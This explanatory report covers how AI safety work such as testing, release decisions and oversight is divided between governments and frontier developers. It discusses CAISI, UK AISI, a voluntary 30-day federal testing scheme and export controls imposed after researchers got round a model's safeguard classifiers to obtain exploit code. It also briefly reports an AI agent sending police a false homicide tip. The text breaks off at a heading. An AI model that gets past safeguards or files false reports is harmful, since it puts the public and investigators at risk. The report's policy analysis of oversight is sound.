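# How AI safety functions move between governments and private developers

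## Safety functions, who can hold them, and what counts as a shift

A handful of private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. The skills that let these models write software or explain biology could also help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Since 2023 governments and companies have been working out who should guard against such harm, a role usually called "responsibility for AI safety". It includes writing the rules, testing the models and acting when a company breaks a rule, and one body need not do all three. Aviation, nuclear power and banking divide up similar jobs, some of which have moved between the state and private firms over the decades.

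Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests some of their models. It was originally called the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI (AP, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, tests frontier models and studies how to reduce their risks. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under binding EU law. Private evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models by arrangement with the developers.

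### Seven functions

A safety function is one identifiable job in keeping a technology safe. Setting standards means writing down what safe practice looks like. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency and CAISI's parent, did this when it announced key practices for handling incidents during model training and evaluation. Testing means finding out what a model can do or tends to do, and a structured test of this kind is usually called an "evaluation". UK AISI, for instance, tested how well models could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much more quickly, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Deciding on release is another function, which a developer's managers perform when they read the test results and choose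 whether to launch the model, hold it back or launch it with more safeguards.

Monitoring starts once people use the model. A company that pays outsiders to report ways round its safeguards is monitoring, and so is one that watches its own traffic for misuse. Auditing is easy to confuse with testing. A tester examines the model, while an auditor examines the company and asks whether it does what the rules or its own promises require. An auditor might go through access records, for example, to see whether only the staff who need a model's weights can reach them. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who had them could run it.)

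Investigating means finding out why something went wrong. AP describes a recent case in which an AI agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. An investigator would want to know what instructions the agent had, which steps it took and why nobody stopped it. The investigator first has to hear of the event. Slides from a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish two channels for this. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body. Enforcing, the last of the seven, means penalizing whoever breaks a rule, as when a regulator fines a developer for skipping a legally required test.

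One public body can hold several of these jobs at once. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which AP uses as a comparison, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets mandatory national safety standards. CAISI tests AI models, but the standards it works on are voluntary.

### Performing, deciding and answering in law

A single safety function can have more than one holder. Its allocation has three parts: who performs it, who makes the final decisions about it, and who is legally responsible when it fails.

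In a hypothetical country, the law bars developers from releasing a model until a state agency has seen the results of a test of whether it can help people make biological weapons. Engineers at a developer called Larch test their company's new model, since they know it best, and send the results to the agency, which permits the release. Six months later, a user bypasses the safeguards and people are harmed. A court orders Larch to pay damages, because under the law a permit does not relieve a developer of liability. In this case, Larch performs the test, the state decides whether the model can be released, and Larch is liable for the harm. If the agency later hired its own engineers to run the test, testing would move to the state, but the state would still decide on release and Larch would still be liable.

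Some proposals for AI would move the parts of a safety function one at a time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" that begins with companies testing their own models and sharing the results. Independent testers, such as the government institutes, gradually take over more of the testing. Regulators would decide only later whether a high-risk model may be released, and they could require more tests or safeguards first.

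Responsibility for standards can split in a similar way. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk about his time on the staff of the US AI Safety Institute, gives the example of digital watermarking, which marks content so people can tell an AI system made it. A legislature can easily require watermarks, but it lacks the expertise to write the technical standard. Reich adds that this isn't a lawmaker's role anyway, so the detail has to come from the profession.

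The third part, legal responsibility, gets less attention than the other two, though it determines who pays after an accident. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance arrangements, has separate indicators for whether laws spell out the duties of developers, companies that provide AI services, organisations that deploy them, end users and regulators. A country could do well on the first indicator and badly on the last, in which case developers would have duties but no agency would have clear procedures for checking that developers meet them.

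*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assigns each job to one kind of institution: governments lead and regulate, companies disclose information and accept audits, and research institutions evaluate independently. This is clear enough as a statement of who should do what, but less useful as a description of what happens, because developers also test and government institutes also do research.

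### Four kinds of shift

A shift is a change in at least one of the three parts of allocation. There are four kinds of shift.

In a delegation, the state keeps legal authority over a function and lets a private body perform it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours something close to this for audits, with private firms doing most of the work while governments set baseline standards and oversee the auditors. This would count as delegation only if the state had legal authority over the audits. If developers hire auditors voluntarily, the arrangement is private, even if officials approve of it.

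In a takeover, the state begins to perform functions or make decisions that private bodies previously handled. The last stage of the release-gate proposal would be a takeover of the release decision.

Withdrawal means that the state stops performing or requiring a function and leaves it to anyone willing to do it. In October 2023, for example, US President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies training large models to share their safety-test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls the order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Developers could still test their models and share the results with the government, but the order no longer required them to.

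The fourth kind is addition, where a second body takes up a function while the first continues to perform it. When the American and British institutes began testing models, developers kept testing their own. Outsiders can mistake an addition for a takeover, and this worried people at the US institute, although companies still decided whether to release their models. Reich recalls that the staff were "always at pains" to deny being a safety certification agency, since they ran a narrow range of tests on specific risks and did not assess a model's ordinary uses.

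### Capacity

Whether a body can take up a function depends on its capacity, which has four parts: skilled staff, money, access to what is being regulated, and legal power. These come from different sources, so a body may have one without the others. A legislature can grant legal power by a vote, but experienced engineers have to be willing to work for the state. Access often depends on the company that owns the model.

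The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has most of what it needs except the power to compel anyone. It has more than 100 technical staff, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It can test leading models, and its annual budget is about eight times CAISI's. Because it has no regulatory powers, it can warn the developer and the government if it finds a danger, but it cannot forbid a release.

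CAISI is short of money as well. When Reich left in January 2025, Congress had neither authorised nor funded the institute, and the Commerce Department paid for it out of what Reich calls "couch change". Stanford University lent him to the government at no cost. By November 2026, AP reports, the office had $10 million a year and no permanent leader. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, its mandate rests on voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards. It does have a role in the current administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

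Private evaluators depend on developers for access, and AP points out that the large AI companies can limit what these evaluators see or do without their evaluations altogether. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A good weapons test may therefore need both a model that only the company has and secret information that only a government has.

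Governments can also have legal power but lack the people to use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives this as a reason for leaving audits mainly to private firms, since most governments struggle to build and keep expertise and to match the pace of private innovation. Figures in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* help explain this. Around 70 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and elsewhere went to industry by the early 2020s, up from about 20 percent two decades earlier. In 2021, Google spent $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic research on AI.

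The same essay argues that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa. A body may therefore have all four parts of capacity and still not take on a safety function.

### The position in July 2023

In mid-2023 developers held nearly every safety function. On 21 July President Biden convened seven companies at the White House (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to announce eight commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) summarises them, and its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights,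 reward outsiders who report faults, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The other two commitments cover research on societal risks and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Set against the seven functions, the commitments left large gaps.

| Function | Main holder in July 2023 | What the commitments added |
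|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Developers, with voluntary guidance from NIST | A forum for shared standards |
| Testing | Developers | Red-teaming by insiders and outside experts |
| Deciding on release | Developers | No outside body with a veto |
| Monitoring | Developers | Rewards for outsiders who report faults |
| Auditing | No settled holder | Some outside oversight, with no named auditor |
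| Investigating | Developers | Information sharing, with no named investigator |
| Enforcing | Courts and agencies, under general law | No new penalties |

Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, so they did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were already on the market.

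The White House text describes the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Apple joined in July 2024.

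Reich thinks the companies were easy to persuade, though he did not observe the negotiations directly. Government testing let them say that they were not evaluating themselves, and it might protect them if a disaster led to claims against them.

The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the voluntary commitments, so this allocation of safety functions made it hard to establish how far the companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only months before, scored lowest at 13 percent. On the protection of model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.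 These scores measure disclosure, so a low one does not prove a broken promise. A company may guard its weights well without publishing how, and only one of the eight commitments obliged the companies to report publicly.

### Questions for each case

A comparison between an AI testing institute and, say, an aircraft regulator needs the same questions for both:

1. Which function moved, and which part of its allocation?
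2. From whom did it move, and to whom?
3. What change in capacity, or what event, came before the move?
4. What check remained on the new holder?
5. How did it turn out?
6. Did anyone later reverse it?

The third question covers only what happened before the shift. An accident may precede a new law that legislators had already drafted, and a regulator may lose staff for years before anyone changes its duties, so the order of events is only a clue to the cause. The fourth question matters because a function can move safely to a new holder if someone competent still oversees that holder.

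When Executive Order 14110 was revoked, for example, the state gave up a requirement that supported its monitoring of developers, and no other body gained the power to demand the test results. The revocation followed a change of president, and CAISI's predecessor had not lost its staff or its access beforehand. The remaining check was the set of voluntary commitments made in 2023, which no company had abandoned as far as Reich knew in March 2025. The outcome is difficult to judge without knowing what developers would have reported under the order. As for reversal, in September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary safety pact. By early November, AP reports, his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

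## Testing AI models: company laboratories and government institutes

Until late 2023, only a developer's own staff and the outsiders it invited tested its frontier models before release. Britain set up an institute to do its own testing in the run-up to the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and the Biden administration created an American one at about the same time. Neither institute had a legal right to see unreleased models, so both had to persuade companies to share them.

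### From public models to unreleased ones

The British institute began by testing five publicly available large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. It published its first results in May 2024, when it had just over 30 staff in London, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Several models answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as experts with PhDs, and the models could solve basic to intermediate hacking challenges. None could finish longer, more complex tasks without human oversight. All five remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

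These tests came too late to affect a launch. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before release as well as after. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests, and that other frontier developers had not signed one.

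In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article based partly on two people familiar with the center, reports that the center kept testing frontier models much as it had under Biden. Its duties include managing the voluntary agreements, giving developers feedback, testing foreign models and, in theory, coordinating other agencies on AI risks. The Congressional Research Service, however, sees a broader change in federal policy, from safety, meaning giving models human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

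CAISI reached further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers. The same month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the new agreements without explanation. In April, the White House had removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, and his successor resigned within months. In June, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

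### How a government evaluation works

An evaluation starts with an agreement on access. Testers may get the version of a model that customers will use, or one with reduced safeguards. To test the safeguards, they need them switched on, but to find out whether the model could help plan a cyberattack, they need a version that will discuss the subject, because they learn little if it refuses.

The testers then give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Agents are harder to test because they take many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods would check only whether it booked the right flight. But the agent might have made a serious mistake along the way, and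 a tester would have to read every step to find it.

Some of this testing must happen in classified settings, where only people with security clearance can see the tasks and results, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers. Developers also have secrets to protect. An unreleased model may have cost billions of dollars, and a company that gives the government access to it wants to know who can use it and what they may copy.

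In return, the developer gets a list of weaknesses, ideally with enough time to fix them. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of tests and fixes that continues until the developer decides whether to release the model. Outside testers can think of attacks that the developer's staff missed. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

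A test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety than it may look. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that evaluations are becoming less accurate as the systems grow more complex. Company and government laboratories share this problem, so moving a test from one to the other does not solve it.

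### Executive Order 14409

Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement in January 2025, and for more than a year his administration showed little interest in replacing it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners a preview of Mythos, a model that had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's maker) across major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of Trump's executive order on AI would have made government vetting mandatory. A later draft asked for 90 days of access, and Trump abandoned it in May. The version he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* interprets this as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed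 to regulation.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, sets out the testing scheme in Section 3 and assigns it to the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and defends sensitive government networks. The Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, has only a consulting role, through NIST. The agencies had 60 days to carry out the section's first two clauses.

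Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tasks for scoring models) for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which gives officials wide discretion to withhold them. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models will cross a secret threshold. The public won't be able to comment on the criteria, although it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

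Clause (b) provides for a voluntary framework, designed with developers, under which a company could ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The company could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It could work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing these partners.

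The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to give the model to those partners, which may be some time before the public launch. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that 30 days is a maximum. The order does not block a model's release if federal testers haven't finished testing it.

Clause (c) denies the agencies any licensing power. Nobody may read the section as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing an AI model. Federal testers could therefore conclude that a model is dangerous, and under this order its developer could still launch it the next day. (When the administration restricted Mythos and Fable in June 2026, it used export controls.)

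The order's threshold also counts only cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agencies must carry out the order with existing appropriations, and that it remains unclear what resources they will have for technical work such as the benchmark.

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework and said that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Developers are free to decline to take part, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen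 it or when companies would start using it.

This secrecy did not affect all developers equally. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers, who publish their models for others to run and modify, had largely missed the preview. A coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the document. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for information about it.

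The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model. Days later the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, which the AI researcher Gary Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly" in his post *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). There has been no sign since then that the White House has published the full text.

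### Budgets, staff and findings

The Associated Press puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year and UK AISI's at about eight times that. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. Multiplying these figures gives similar totals for UK AISI, about $80 million using the Associated Press's figures and about $90 million using Transformer's.

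| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding in 2026 | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Roughly $80–90 million (arithmetic) |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff |
| Vulnerabilities credited in the GPT-5.6 and Mythos/Fable documentation | None | Multiple |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

The third row comes from Transformer and is the closest thing to a public comparison of output. It probably understates CAISI's work, because developers may have fixed flaws CAISI reported without naming the center, or may have been unable to describe those flaws in public. A count of completed evaluations would be fairer, but outsiders can't make one while the administration stops CAISI from publishing. Transformer also describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment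 work at OpenAI.

UK AISI has advantages beyond money. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI tested the new Anthropic model days before the administration restricted it in June, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision.

The 30-day window could occupy about 16 testers on average, according to a rough estimate based on ten notable releases or announcements between April and the end of September 2026. This incomplete sample consists of the Mythos preview, GPT-5.5-Cyber, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (counted once, since they share a system card), GPT-5.6, Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 4 Argon. If every one had used the full window, the government would have had 300 model-days of access over 183 days, or an average of between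 one and two models in testing at a time. The estimate assumes a team of ten people per model.

The number of testers needed can rise well above the average when releases cluster. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out Astra two days later. On 22 September, the two companies launched Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna. If a 30-day testing window had preceded each release, all five windows would have been open at the end of August, requiring 50 testers (arithmetic). CAISI has less than a third of UK AISI's staff, probably only a few dozen people for all its work. Some of these models might not have met the secret threshold, and the NSA could supply testers, though the order does not specify how many. Still, in a month like that, a small office would have to choose between testing for less time and testing fewer models.

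The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee marked up in late June, would write CAISI's role into law and modestly raise its funding, to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted an amount closer to the $100 million in a separate draft, the Great American AI Act, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The AI Security and Innovation Act also calls for a study of whether CAISI should move from NIST to another Commerce office or become a standalone agency within the department, and whether it needs more authority. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this money CAISI could do its present work "a little bit better, and a little bit more". The legal mandate might help more than the money, since future administrations would need Congress's approval to close the center or change its duties.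 But the bill would not require any developer to submit a model.

### Objections to the NSA's role and the case for voluntary access

The director of the NSA helps set the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch mistakes. For example, if the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, the people applying it would be the same people who overlooked that attack when they designed it.

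Liu proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research and development centers, which are private or university-run organisations that do long-term research for the government. Her examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centers already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra step would take time and resources, but Liu considers this manageable because the centers already work for the Pentagon.

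This would be a delegation, and it would address concerns about developers' influence better than concerns about the NSA's. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and a research center that relies on Pentagon contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA that the benchmark is wrong. Publishing at least part of the assessment method would help, whichever body did the testing.

Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that officials' new role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and the company had sued to overturn the label.

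The administration's main argument for voluntary access is that heavy regulation would slow American innovation. Officials could also set up the framework in 60 days without waiting for Congress, and developers who take part may get closer help from security agencies. UK AISI's record is probably the best evidence that the approach can work, because the institute has examined some of the most capable models before release without any power to demand access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, credits "trusted relationships" with developers for this access. A company that regards the testers as colleagues may also explain a model's weaknesses more freely than one that expects a penalty.

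Voluntary access lets developers refuse, and the riskiest model may come from one that does. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major companies stay out, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. But companies may feel less free to refuse than the order suggests. Ropes & Gray observes that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most competitors join. The government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June give developers another reason to cooperate.

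### Which government tests first

In September 2026, UK AISI learned that its access to models depended on decisions in Washington. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access beforehand. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

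Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a senior official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

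The official also told Politico that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Both accounts can be true if American testers saw Astra first and finished early enough for UK AISI to test it before release. The request might also explain why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1, but the company gave no public reason, saying only that access was limited to US organisations.

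On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. When a Bloomberg reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

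UK AISI in effect needs the consent of both developers and the US government, and it has no power over either. A developer can decline to share a model, and the US government can pressure a willing developer to withhold it. Having eight times CAISI's budget did not protect UK AISI from either problem.

### Addition or takeover?

Government institutes have added a second set of tests rather than taking over testing from developers. Developers still run most tests, both before and after government testers do their work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all carry out internal evaluations, hire outside red teams and run limited early-access programmes before major launches. Clause (c) leaves the release decision with the developer, and the order does not move legal responsibility for a harmful model from the company to the state.

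Private testing is growing too. In December 2026, the six companies that had signed the president's September safety accord met with his AI task force. They agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn had already asked what role government testing would play if companies were setting up internal systems and hiring their own evaluators. One plausible answer is classified cyber testing, which a private auditor would struggle to do without government secrets.

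Parts of the American arrangement come closer to a government takeover. Anthropic chose its own partners for the Mythos preview, but a developer that joins the framework chooses them with the government. For a few weeks in September, the administration also tried to decide whether foreign institutes could test American models, a decision previously left to developers. Both steps depended on the companies' cooperation, and the administration reversed the second.

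Responsibilities also shifted within the US government. In 2024 a civilian institute in the Commerce Department dealt with the developers and could publish its findings. By late 2026 the NSA's director decided which models counted as covered, under a framework that the public could not read. In October the news website The Information reported, according to CNA, that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Some observers told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money, while critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

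## Deciding whether an AI model is released and how it is used

Executive Order 14409 gave federal testers no power to block a release. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of a model at the White House's request, and in September it shelved another for its own reasons. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also been fighting since early 2026 over what the military may do with a model once it has one.

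### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work on computer security. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

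A person close to the company told Reuters that the federal government had helped test Fable 5 before release and had approved its deployment (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The approval, which no law required, lasted three days.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

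Although Lutnick did not tell the company to cut off Americans, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that shutting off access may also have served a political purpose. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

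Talks continued almost daily, and on 15 June Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. He let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, and to foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, roughly 100 companies and federal agencies were on it. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards but stayed offline for everybody, because Lutnick was now approving individual customers and Fable 5 was meant for the general public.

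The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if the company broke these commitments.

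Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. It promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic presents much of this as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. Lutnick's letter made that cooperation less voluntary, because Anthropic can now lose its newest products if it falls short.

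### The trigger, and what officials have not explained

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, declined to confirm this when a House committee asked him in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government's action "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks.

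The two sides disagree about what Amazon's finding meant. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said it had reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

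Anthropic later tested the claim by giving the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. If these results are right, the shutdown withheld very little that attackers couldn't get from other models. But the results come from the company with the most to gain from them, and they cover only what Amazon's researchers extracted. An official could reasonably have worried more about what someone else might extract the same way than about those few vulnerabilities, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model.

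That worry is hard to settle because, as Anthropic points out, developers and governments have no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. The company and several partners have proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it

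Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first. A technique that opened up a whole class of harmful behaviour, which the industry calls a "universal jailbreak", would score high on the second as well. No tester had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

Anthropic fixed the immediate problem by training a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The new classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI has published nothing that confirms or contradicts this.

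Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but he did not say how Amazon's finding related to that risk. He also did not explain why the order included Mythos 5. Its users were trusted partners who already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way round Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. The government has not said what standard Anthropic met on 30 June that it had not met on 12 June, or why it did not treat models with comparable hacking ability the same way.

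### The "is informed" letter

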